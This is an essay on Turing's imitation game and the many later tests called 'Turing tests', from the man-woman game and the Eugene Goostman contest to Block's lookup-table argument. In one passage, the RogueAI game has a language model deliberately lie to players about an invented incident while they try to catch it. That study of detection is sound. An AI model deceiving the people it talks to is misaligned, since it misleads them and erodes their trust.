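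Adam and colleagues conclude that men fail the Turing test. This makes no sense on Turing's wording, because men cannot fall short of a standard set by their own result. The evidence that interrogators did better than chance is also weak, since it reaches the usual level of significance only if one ignores the possibility that they did worse than chance. The interrogators also could not ask follow-up questions, although Adam and colleagues had picked the 15 questions because they tended to expose men.

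The two experiments are compatible with a baseline of 50 per cent but don't establish one. The New Zealand result fits a true rate anywhere from 41 to 71 per cent. A machine that succeeded half the time would pass if the true rate were 41 per cent and fail badly if it were 71. The rate may also vary with place, period and participants, since it depends on how differently men and women live and talk and on how much they know about each other.

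A rate of 50 per cent results when the interrogator cannot tell the players apart at all. Using it as the pass mark therefore requires the machine to be indistinguishable from the other player. Under Turing's question, it need only do as well as a man. The two standards are the same if men are perfect pretenders.

Even if later experiments confirmed the figure for men's success rate, Sterrett would lose only part of her case. An experimenter could skip the men's games and still put the machine in the man's place, with an unsuspecting interrogator and a woman as player B. The machine would then have the same task as the men whose success rate the experimenter assumed. The figure would not justify returning to the standard test, where the task is different.

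I think a more serious worry is that men may succeed half the time without much effort. If people cannot tell men from women in a typed chat about films and university courses, a man can get through most of the conversation by answering normally, and his success is weak evidence of resourcefulness. A control experiment could settle this by having interrogators read chats by men and women who were not pretending, with any direct statements of sex removed, and guess who was who. Neither Adam and colleagues nor Temtsin and colleagues report such a control.

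### Habits, stereotypes and pretence

A man in the man-woman game must overcome a lifetime of answering as a man. A computer has never been a man, and if it can write as a woman as readily as it can write as anyone else, it may have no natural answer to hold back. It can then reach the same goal as the man without the self-criticism that Sterrett values.

Sterrett would reply that a machine that learns acquires learned responses, and so habits of its own. She has in mind the biases that programs pick up in training, and she argues that an AI able to recognise and override them would be wise rather than merely clever. Language models certainly have habits, since developers train them to be helpful assistants, and Temtsin and colleagues had to tell GPT-4-Turbo not to act like one. The machine would have to suppress its assistant's manner, just as the man has to suppress his masculine one.

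This answers the objection for most current language models, but not for every possible machine. Imagine a program trained only on letters and diaries by women. It would have A's role but, like B, could give its ordinary answers, and it would win many games without suppressing anything. The interrogator could not tell this program from one that had worked out what a woman would say, but an experimenter could, at least roughly, by asking the program the same questions outside the game. If its ordinary answers would have given it away but its answers in the game did not, it has at least adapted them to the task. Sterrett's argument needs a check like this because a success rate does not show how a player succeeded.

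Kind, in *Computing Machinery and Sexual Difference*, objects that the man-woman game directs attention to superficial things. Interrogators are likely to ask about appearance, jobs and pastimes, and the players, even the woman, will fall back on traditional ideas of womanhood. If she is five feet ten, has very short hair or drives racing cars, telling the truth may hurt her chances. Kind allows that an interrogator could instead ask about moral dilemmas or social justice, where a stereotype would be less useful, but doubts that many would think of it. *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence* objects that researchers who consider impersonating a woman the stronger test have not explained what they mean by gender.

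Part of the answer is that men can use stereotypes too. If a few stock phrases about clothes are enough to fool the interrogator, the men's success rate will rise and the machine will have more to match. The baseline keeps the contest fair in this respect but doesn't make it difficult, and a machine that matches people at an easy task has not shown much. Sterrett's example of the sponge diver has the same weakness. The impostor had to think quickly, but "sharks" is the first thing most people would say about danger in the sea. Defending the original test therefore requires assuming that interrogators will keep asking questions until the obvious answers run out.

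Kind also observes that a man who wins the game has not become a woman. He has shown that he is good at pretending, and the natural conclusion is that a winning machine is good at pretending too. This is an objection to the argument that a machine must be intelligent because it was mistaken for an intelligent being. The objection does not apply to Sterrett, who would agree that the machine is a good pretender but holds that pretending well is itself an exercise of intelligence, even though the identity is false.

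Hayes and Ford agree with Sterrett about what the game demands. The machine would have to work out what would sound most like a woman in each answer, and a successful player would have to think constantly about the impression he was making. They consider this a defect because they see no reason for AI researchers to pursue such a specialised and artificial skill. That is a good reason not to make the game a research goal, but it hardly counts against treating success as evidence of thinking. If anything, it supports Sterrett, since Hayes and Ford assume that a machine could not win without a great deal of strategic thought.

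### Other identities

If the game does not depend on gender, it should work with other differences between people. The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues have used it to study how far someone can learn to talk like the members of a group without sharing their abilities. In some games, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal colour vision questioned them alongside someone who really had it. In others, people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, pretended to have it. The judges found the colour-blind players harder to catch. Collins argues that this is because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour and learn to join in, whereas few people spend their lives among those with perfect pitch.

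The human players in these games faced the kind of task that Sterrett wants, but her account does not fit the colour-blind players very well. They had been talking about red and green since childhood and probably had few telltale answers to suppress. They seem to have succeeded more because they had absorbed a way of speaking than because they improvised cleverly in the game.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) applied the structure to single individuals. Its Personal Imitation Game has three players who know one another. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with a target, who behaves normally, and an impersonator, who tries to pass as the target. The interrogator knows whom the impersonator is imitating and has to say which player is really that person. The players discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper,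 so the interrogator cannot simply ask what he gave the target for a birthday.

Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with ten groups of three human players, who took turns in each role. The interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent, which is no better than chance in a sample of this size. Knowing the other players well did not consistently help them. Close friends may be good at spotting an impostor, but they are also more convincing as impostors. In the group with the closest relationships, the interrogators were wrong every time, but in two other close-knit groups they were right every time.

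They then built a system to impersonate the lead author, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. It drew on an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, along with a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, a search program found 50 passages from the archive that resembled the current conversation and added them to the model's instructions. Twenty of his friends took part in pairs and were not told that one of the players would be a machine.

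In ten rounds, the system took the author's place and played against a friend impersonating him. The interrogator chose the system in seven. In twenty other rounds, the system played against the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in 13. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Others had noticed oddities without suspecting an AI. One complained of too many emojis, and another said the real author would have pushed back when somebody called him incompetent.

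These games come closer to the original test than the New Zealand experiment did, because the interrogators did not expect a machine and the players had a particular person to imitate. They also permit a version of Turing's comparison. Human impersonators fooled the interrogator in 13 of 30 rounds against a real target (43 per cent), and the system did so in seven of 20 (35 per cent). The system did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be luck. The comparison is also loose, because the human rounds involved different targets and interrogators, and because the author was conducting two chats at once when he played against the system.

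The information missing from the system's instructions matters more for Sterrett's argument. The instructions described how the author wrote and what he was like, but did not mention an interrogator, a rival or a game of deception. The human impersonators knew that they had to mislead someone and could plan their answers to do so. The system still passed as the author in a third of its rounds against him. Twenty rounds are too few to establish the true rate, which might be as low as 18 per cent, but the system had some success by copying the author's way of talking from a detailed record, without being told that it was deceiving anybody.

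## How the phrase "Turing test" came to cover many different tests

Wellyanto and colleagues kept the two hidden players, the live conversation and the impostor from Turing's game. Many other procedures called "Turing tests" keep much less of it, and some involve no conversation. Turing was the first to change the rules, in a radio discussion fifteen months after his paper appeared.

### The jury of 1952

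On 14 January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC estimated the audience at about 100,000, according to Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man by answering questions. A jury, whose members "should not be expert about machines", replaces the lone interrogator. The jury questions one hidden player at a time, "quite a number of times", and in some sessions the player really is a man. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury.

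This version has no man-woman games to supply a baseline. Turing also did not say what proportion of the jury counts as "considerable", so it might be a fifth or more than half.

Proudfoot reports that the jury may otherwise ask anything, and that Turing said their questions do not really have to be questions, just as in a law court. Turing also allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Newman expected it to be a long time before a machine stood any chance if no questions were barred. Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years", or 2052 at the earliest.

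Turing said this could be called a test of whether the machine thinks, but that the name would beg the question, so he proposed calling the machines that pass "Grade A." He added that asking whether machines can pass is not the same as asking whether they think, but that it was near enough for the discussion.

### How the phrase caught on

In 1950 Turing mostly wrote "imitation game" and used the word "test" only a few times. By 1952 he was saying "my test". Other people took a while to settle on a name, and in 1956 Shannon and McCarthy still called it "the Turing definition of thinking".

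The exact first use of "Turing test" is uncertain, but the phrase was in print by 1968, when Arthur C. Clarke used it in the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Clarke's version, a machine is thinking if someone can hold a long conversation with it, by typewriter or microphone, without being able to tell its replies from a man's. HAL, the spaceship's computer, passes easily. This version has no rival player and no baseline, and it treats a pass as proof of thought. Readers could therefore learn the phrase and the simplified test together, four years before the first formal trial.

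That trial tested PARRY, a program that Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wrote to simulate a patient with paranoia. In 1972 Colby and his colleagues had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real patients without telling them that a program was involved. Other psychiatrists then tried to pick out the real patients from the transcripts. Temtsin and colleagues note that this second group found the task difficult. Its members were right about 52 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

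Colby's team described the procedure as "Turing-like", which was a fair qualification because the psychiatrists who gave the verdicts could not ask questions, and those who asked the questions were not looking for a machine. Turing's interrogator both asks the questions and gives the verdict, so he can follow up whatever makes him suspicious. PARRY's role was also easy. A paranoid patient may take offence, change the subject or refuse to answer, so when a program does these things because it cannot follow the question, a psychiatrist can attribute them to paranoia. But Colby wanted to know whether PARRY was a good model of paranoia, not whether it could think, so it made sense to ask psychiatrists.

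### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, sponsored the first regular contest, which ran from 1991 to 2019. In the early years, according to Temtsin and colleagues, a judge talked with one hidden player at a time, and only about a single topic that the player had chosen. The judges ranked the players by how human they seemed. The best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars.

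The bronze medal went to the top-ranked program each year, however poor the programs were, so winning it did not mean passing a test. The restriction to one topic also helped the programs. The first winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, which suited a program that could not keep to the point. Five of the ten judges took it for a human. The organisers dropped the restriction in 1995.

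The organisers also changed what a program had to do for the larger prizes. At first, they offered $100,000 for passing the two-player version. From 1994, they offered a silver medal, worth $25,000, for convincing half the jury, and the $100,000 went with a gold medal that also required a program to deal with sights and sounds. No program ever won either medal. Temtsin and colleagues explain that the organisers raised the requirement partly because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought. But if a program can get better at the game without thinking, then success in the game is doubtful evidence of thinking, and adding pictures and sounds does not obviously solve that problem.

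The Loebner Prize contest changed from two players to three in 2004, so that each judge compared a program and a hidden human as a pair. Judges had five minutes with each player in 2003, more than twenty with a pair after the change, five with a pair in 2008, and later twenty-five. In 2008 the winner, Elbot, misled three of the twelve judges. The last contest, in 2019, had no hidden humans, and members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with what they knew were programs. Mitsuku, which had won four times under the older rules, won again. A "Loebner Prize winner" might therefore have made whimsical conversation with one judge at a time, competed against a hidden human for twenty-five minutes, or chatted with visitors at an exhibition.

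### Eugene Goostman and the 30 per cent pass mark

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each tested five programs. In each test, the judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a program and a human side by side. One of the programs, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and ten of the judges (33 per cent) failed to identify it as a machine.

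The next day, in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), Warwick declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. According to the announcement, a machine passed if it fooled people "more than 30% of the time" in a series of five-minute conversations. The press picked up the story immediately, and Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* lists a dozen or so headlines, including the Washington Post's "A computer just passed the Turing Test in landmark trial".

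The 30 per cent figure comes from Turing's forecast for the end of the century. It becomes a pass mark only if one restates 70 per cent right as 30 per cent wrong, drops the date, and treats the forecast as a rule. Others have since repeated this pass mark as Turing's own standard. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, refers to "Turing's 30% criterion", and *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*, a review for eye doctors, gives 30 per cent as the rule for passing and Eugene as a program that passed.

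The 30 per cent mark is also low. Judges who guessed would be wrong half the time, so judges who are wrong only 30 per cent of the time can still tell people from machines fairly well. Thirty verdicts are too few to show reliably whether Eugene's true success rate was above or below the mark, since it could plausibly have been anywhere from 19 to 51 per cent. In a similar contest at Bletchley Park two years earlier, the same program had convinced 29 per cent of the judges.

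Copeland set out the main objection in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, arguing that Warwick and Shah had mistaken a prediction for a criterion for passing. He added that Turing did not expect a machine to pass until at least 2050, and so cannot have thought that misleading 30 per cent of interrogators by 2000 was enough. The 2050 date comes from Turing's 1952 broadcast, but Copeland does not need it, since Turing's 1950 sentence is a forecast on any reading.

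Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, concede that Turing's sentence seems to have been written "more in the sense of a prediction", but reply that it is the only place where he gives figures for his test, and that this is direction enough. They also point out that their judges saw a human and a machine side by side, which makes a program's task harder than in the two-player version.

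A contest needs a standard of success, so it is fair to ask critics for a better one. Turing supplied one in the success rate of men in the man-woman game, but Warwick and Shah treat that game as a separate subject. Their own test combines a number from Turing's 1950 forecast with a jury from his 1952 broadcast. They kept to five minutes partly because programs were not ready for anything longer. That limit is sensible if the aim is a lively contest, but it means the organisers adapted the test to what the programs could do.

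Warwick and Shah also departed from Turing in how judges gave their verdicts, though this has had less attention. Turing's interrogator has to say which player is which, but their judges could mark each player separately as human, machine or "Unsure", and an "Unsure" about a machine counted in its favour. One of the ten verdicts that gave Eugene a pass came from a robotics expert who decided that both players were human, although the organisers had told the judges that one of them was a machine. When asked his weight, Eugene had replied that his grandfather taught him not to disclose such things, while the human had simply answered the questions. If the judge had been forced to choose between them, he might well have correctly identified the human.

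Warwick and Shah describe a strange consequence of this scoring. In one conversation at the Royal Society, the program Cleverbot sent no messages, apparently because of a technical fault, and the judge marked it "Unsure". They observe that a machine could pass by staying silent, and that it might as well be switched off. This results mainly from letting the judges abstain, though Warwick and Shah treat it as a quirk of Turing's test. If a judge had to decide which of two players was human, and one chatted about television while the other never replied, the judge would presumably pick the one who chatted.

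Warwick and Shah think Eugene passed the Turing test, but they do not think it was intelligent. So in their view, the test never was a test of human-level intelligence, and a pass shows only that a machine can keep up its own version of human conversation for a short time. Copeland thinks the test is extremely hard, so Eugene cannot have passed it. They hardly disagree about the program, and their dispute is mostly about which procedure should be called the Turing test.

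Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, wrote in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* that to pass the Turing test, a machine would have to match the verbal capacity of a real pen-pal over a lifetime, and that fooling some percentage of people for five minutes is irrelevant. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported the doubts of Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher there. Warwick and Shah quote him as saying that of course nobody had passed the test, since human-level AI was still a long way off. They rightly object to this argument, because the test is useless if we must first decide whether a machine is intelligent to know whether it has passed. Their objection does not apply to Shanahan's other point, that Turing would have wanted much longer conversations before speaking of human-level AI.

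Even by the 30 per cent mark, Eugene was probably not the first program to pass. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, noted in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled Turing's forecast some thirty-five years early. ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's remarks back into questions. PC Therapist misled half its judges in 1991. Warwick answered that a true Turing test does not fix the topic beforehand, which rules out PC Therapist. That condition less easily rules out a version of Cleverbot that won 59 per cent of 1,334 votes at an Indian festival in 2011, although most of those votes came from the audience.

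Critics also complained that the judges made allowances for a foreign child. Eugene's creator, Vladimir Veselov, intended this, and said that the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Turing's rules do not forbid such a persona, and Proudfoot thinks that the tricks Turing allowed in 1952 would include posing as a foreigner. But like PARRY's paranoia, the persona makes the result less informative, because the judge could blame Eugene's age or his English when he dodged a question.

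### Other tests with Turing's name

Some later tests require more of the machine than conversation. In 1989 Harnad proposed the *total Turing test*, in which the machine must perceive and act, as well as converse, like a person. The machine therefore needs a robot body, which Turing had deliberately kept out of the game. Temtsin and colleagues mention a stricter proposal by Paul Schweizer (1998), the "truly total" Turing test, in which machines must also develop human abilities for themselves.

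Other tests restrict the subject. In the *Feigenbaum test*, which the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed in 2003, an expert in a field such as medicine questions a colleague and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The *moral Turing test* of Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000) restricts the conversation to morality. They noticed that a machine could fail by behaving better than people do, so they suggested asking instead which player is less moral.

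CAPTCHA, the name for puzzles that ask website visitors to type out distorted letters, stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The judge is a computer, and most of the candidates are people. By 2014 Google's engineers had a program that solved such puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy. This weakened the puzzles as a way to tell people from programs, but it would be odd to conclude that the program could think.

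The game-bot contest, which began in 2008, replaced conversation with a shooting game. Judges played with chat turned off and rated how human the other players seemed. In 2012 two bots earned higher ratings than the human players, who averaged only 41 per cent. But the human players were trying to win and had no reason to care whether they looked human.

In the *ideological Turing test*, a person rather than a machine tries to pass for a political opponent. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberals in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six and vote on which was the impostor. He proposed that the economist Paul Krugman, a liberal, do the same among libertarians. Caplan thought that people who understand their opponents' views should be able to pass.

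*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) uses two machines and no hidden human. They argue that fluent writing is no longer a rare sign of thought, so people should ask whether they can trust a machine, not whether they are talking to one. In their online game, a player questions two language models about an invented incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. One model must tell the truth and the other may lie. The player then chooses which to shut off. During a three-day trial in Italian, players completed 415 games and found the liar in 56.6 per cent of them, slightly more often than by guessing. A simple rule based on which model gave shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers was right 75.6 per cent of the time.

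Mei and colleagues (2024) used no interrogator in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They gave ChatGPT a personality questionnaire, had it play economic games that measure traits such as trust and fairness, and compared its answers and choices with records from tens of thousands of people. GPT-4, the newer of the two models they tested, fell within the human range, though it tended to be more cooperative than the average person.

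The table shows how much of Turing's game each test keeps.

| Test | Who decides | Live questioning | Hidden human rival | Deception | Baseline or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test (1950) | Interrogator | Yes | Yes, a woman | Yes | Men's success rate |
| Standard test, three-player | Interrogator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass mark, often 50 per cent |
| Turing's broadcast (1952) | Jury | Yes | No, one player at a time | Yes | "Considerable" part of the jury |
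| PARRY (1972) | Psychiatrists reading transcripts | Only by the interviewers | Yes, real patients | Yes, by simulation | Guessing |
| Eugene Goostman (2014) | Judges, who may abstain | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 per cent pass mark |
| Total Turing test | People dealing with a robot | Yes, and physical tasks | Not essential | Not the aim | Full range of human abilities |
| Feigenbaum test | Expert | Yes, in one field | Yes, another expert | Yes | Guessing |
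| Moral Turing test | Interrogator | Yes, on morality | Yes | Yes | Guessing |
| CAPTCHA | Computer | No | No | Only if a program attempts it | Correct solution |
| Game-bot contest | Judges who also play | No, play only | Yes | By the bot | Human players' ratings |
| Ideological Turing test | Supporters of the view | Yes | Yes, real supporters | Yes, by a human | Another human impostor |
| RogueAI | Player | Yes | No, a second machine | One machine may lie | Guessing |
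| Mei and colleagues | Statistical comparison | No | No, stored human data | No | Range of human answers |

The ideological Turing test involves no machine, but it is closer to the man-woman game than most tests for machines are. A person pretends to belong to a group alongside real members, people who know the group well ask the questions, and a second pretender is included for comparison. One could replace Caplan with a language model and ask whether it did as well as he did, which is the form of Turing's 1950 question.

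RogueAI also preserves a pair of players of the same kind, one honest and one free to mislead, which Eugene's judges did not have. But Candussio and colleagues have no games in which a person lied. People might find human liars just as hard to catch with a few typed questions, and the result would then reveal more about how well people detect lies than about language models.

### When loose use does harm

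The name "Turing test" is harmless when applied to typing out distorted letters for a website, because nobody supposes that this will settle whether machines can think. It does harm when people take the result of one test as the answer to another test's question. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), published in the magazine The Week on 9 June 2026, reported that two language models had passed. It described the test, quoting The Independent, as determining whether a machine can "show the same intelligence as a human being".

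The study behind the headline does not support that description. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the standard test and counted a model as passing if interrogators could not pick out the human more often than by guessing. They did not run the man-woman game, so they had no result for Turing's original comparison. They also suggest that the test may measure human-likeness rather than intelligence directly. Rao's article also discusses the danger that machines will deceive people, and the study is good evidence for that. But the article's sentence about intelligence relies on the authority of a different test, which Copeland and others believe is much harder.

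Researchers blur the difference as well as journalists. Jones and Bergen wrote "a standard" test in their title, but in the paper they call their format "the standard or original Turing test" and conclude that "a machine has now passed the Turing test for the first time". Warwick had made much the same claim about Eugene twelve years earlier.

Calling a test "rigorous" does not show which test was used either. News of Mei and colleagues' study described GPT-4 as passing "a rigorous Turing test". A year later, Temtsin and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo, a model of the same family, "unable to pass a rigorous Turing Test". The two results are compatible because Mei and colleagues studied how GPT-4 fills in questionnaires and plays economic games, while Temtsin and colleagues studied whether people can recognise GPT-4-Turbo in conversation. Someone who saw only the first result might think that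 people could not tell ChatGPT from a human, although at the time it would readily identify itself as an AI when asked. A negative result can also be wrongly applied to claims based on a different test. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that "recent extravagant claims" for such models lack support, although many of those claims came from the two-player version.

One might reply that names often broaden in meaning and that this need not cause harm. "Vaccine" once meant material from cowpox, and nobody is misled when a doctor offers a vaccine against measles. Turing described more than one version of his game, left many details open, and never called it the Turing test. A broad sense of "Turing test", covering any attempt to find out whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a person's, is useful because it shows what many of these procedures have in common.

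This is a good reason to tolerate the wider use, which would be futile to resist anyway. But passing one test doesn't show that a machine would pass another, just as a trial of a measles vaccine doesn't show that a flu vaccine works. The shared name is harmless as long as people keep the evidence for each test separate. The headline of June 2026 could easily have done so with the wording "AI has passed a Turing test", which would have been accurate.

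## The argument that stored answers could pass

In principle, a machine could pass a long Turing test, with skilled interrogators and no fixed topic, by finding every reply in a store of ready-made ones instead of working it out. No real program could have a big enough store, but since the 1950s people have used this imagined case to argue that passing a Turing test does not prove intelligence.

Turing considered a small version of this argument in 1950. Jefferson had said that a machine could signal feelings artificially by "an easy contrivance". Turing took this to mean something like putting a recording of a sonnet in the machine, "with appropriate switching to turn it on from time to time". He did not think Jefferson would call it an easy contrivance if the machine could defend its sonnet in an oral examination with satisfactory and sustained answers. A single recording cannot answer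 follow-up questions, but later writers imagined a machine with a recording for every possible one.

### The dictionary and the gramophone

Shannon and McCarthy described such a machine in their preface to the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*, in a passage quoted in Łupkowski's *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim against the Turing Test* (2024). They wrote that one could in principle design it to have a response to every possible input. Given the latest remark and everything said before it, the machine would look up a suitable response in a "dictionary". It would satisfy what they called the Turing definition of thinking, but few people would say that it thought.

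The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1964 book *Summa technologiae*. He imagined a gramophone the size of a planet, holding a hundred trillion recorded answers. The sound of a question starts the right recording, and the machine understands nothing. Lem saw that the designer would have to record whole sequences of conversation, not just separate answers. He accepted that nobody could build the gramophone, but he asked whether we would have to call it conscious if behaviour alone decided the matter. He thought calling it conscious would be nonsense.

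Both are examples of a *lookup-table machine*, which answers only by finding a stored reply to the whole conversation so far.

### Block's version

Block gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first made the test harder to criticise by removing the human judge, since programs like ELIZA had shown that people are easy to fool. He defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". A machine that passed a test through luck or a gullible judge would not refute this definition. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

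Block then described a machine that would pass the test. A typist can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long conversations. A team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which the second speaker makes sense. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one, and types its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

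In a second design, the programmers write just one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on. The stored conversations form a branching tree, and any actual conversation is a path down it. The programmers may find the replies easier to write if they imagine a particular person giving them. Block suggested his Aunt Bertha in 1981, but the better-known Aunt Bubbles comes from *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block, 1995). Her strange nephew has brought her to a teletype room to answer questions for an hour. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", her stored reply might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!", she might say that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

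The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine that stores a sensible reply at every point in every possible hour-long conversation is possible in principle.
2. It could pass any Turing test lasting up to an hour.
3. It has no intelligence of its own.
4. Therefore the capacity to pass is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in that conversation.

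Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This view rules out only some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them all up. Block would still count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that Shannon and McCarthy had already wanted a definition of thinking to take account of how the machine produces its answers.

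### The size of the table

Block roughly estimated the number of possible conversations. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's test contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations.

The number of plausible conversations is enormous, even for a short exchange. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character. The preceding letters narrow down the next one so much that each extra character only about doubles the number of plausible texts. A conversation of 1,000 characters, or some 200 words, can therefore go in about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, or roughly 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a complete conversation, there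 would be room for only one in every 10²²¹.

The tree design needs less storage because it has only one reply to each remark, so it branches only when the interrogator types. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, there are still about 10¹⁵⁰ paths. A tree with one path per atom would run out after the interrogator had typed about 266 characters, or some fifty words. Lem's hundred trillion recordings would run out after 47 characters. All these figures understate the difficulty, because they count only plausible English and the interrogator may type nonsense.

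Even one kind of question can have too many answers to store in a table. In 2009 the computer scientist Hector Levesque gave the example of adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Each number can take 10¹⁰ values (counting those that begin with zeros), so there are (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible problems. No book could list all the answers, but a child can learn a page of rules for working out any of them. Anyone who reliably gets such problems right must therefore be doing something much more like adding than like looking up answers.

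McDermott worked out what the table would have to contain. If the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time, choosing from 94 visible characters and the space, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages. Limiting the judge mostly to the 10,000 commonest words reduces this to about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. Over fifty exchanges, that comes to around 10^18,350 points at which the table needs a reply. (McDermott's manuscript gives 10^17,500, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes 10^22,278 from the published version, but nothing depends on the difference.)

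The table also has to store when to type each character of every reply, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, the table needs a separate branch for every name the judge could have given. An ordinary program would store the name and reuse it. McDermott does not allow this, because a machine that keeps track of facts and uses them later is doing some of the work that the table was supposed to replace.

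### Whether a pass can rule out a table

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's point that a lookup-table machine is conceivable, so a pass does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a real pass can show that the machine is not using a table.

He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, a questioner asks random questions that a pretender would probably get wrong, and becomes more certain with each right answer. Suppose a judge puts *k* randomly chosen sequences of remarks to a machine, and it responds sensibly to more than 75 per cent of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences, the probability of doing this well would be less than *e*^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The judge can therefore be almost certain that the machine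 could handle at least half of all sequences, including those that nobody tried.

To handle half of all sequences, a lookup-table machine would have to store replies to half of them. Shieber's very generous estimate is that the universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits of information, enough for sequences of only about 670 characters, or 140 words. Tighter estimates of 10¹²⁰ or 10⁹⁰ bits lower the limit further. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, sequences of about 4,000 characters would be too long for the table. Shieber says that 140 words take less than a minute, assuming a normal speaking rate. Typed at 40 words a minute, they would take three and a half minutes, still far less than Block's hour.

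In 1981 Block suggested that the table might exist if matter were infinitely divisible. The tapes might then fit into a space the size of a human head, and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Shieber replies that physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. By 1995 Block described the machine as "only logically possible, not physically possible".

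Shieber's argument is weaker where it assumes that questions are chosen at random. Real interrogators tend to ask about the weather, jobs and hobbies, and programmers can prepare for that. A table that covers a tiny share of the possible conversations might cover a much larger share of the likely ones, especially in the first few exchanges. A short, friendly chat is therefore poor evidence against stored answers. The interrogator has to ask things that nobody would have anticipated, and then ask about the replies. Shieber similarly argues that a published transcript may look impressive but prove nothing if the questioner kept to subjects that the program could handle, and only the questioner knows whether this happened.

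David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed changing the test to exclude the table by requiring that the program be small relative to its performance (described in Shieber 2004). Block had considered a similar amendment to the definition of intelligence, and replied that it concedes his main point because it sets a condition on the machine's inner workings. This is a fair defense of psychologism. But if Shieber is right, experimenters don't need to inspect the program to check its size, because passing a long enough test with open questioning already shows that the machine is not relying on a complete table.

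### Whether the table could think

Block supports his claim that the machine is unintelligent with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by playing each one's moves against the other, so his moves reflect their intelligence rather than his own. Block does not think his claim depends on the intelligence being borrowed, however. If a cosmic accident had produced the same table with no programmers, the machine would be just as stupid, because it would still only search a list. He admits that he cannot say what richer kind of processing intelligence requires, but replies that we can reject a definition of life under which paper clips are alive without having a better one.

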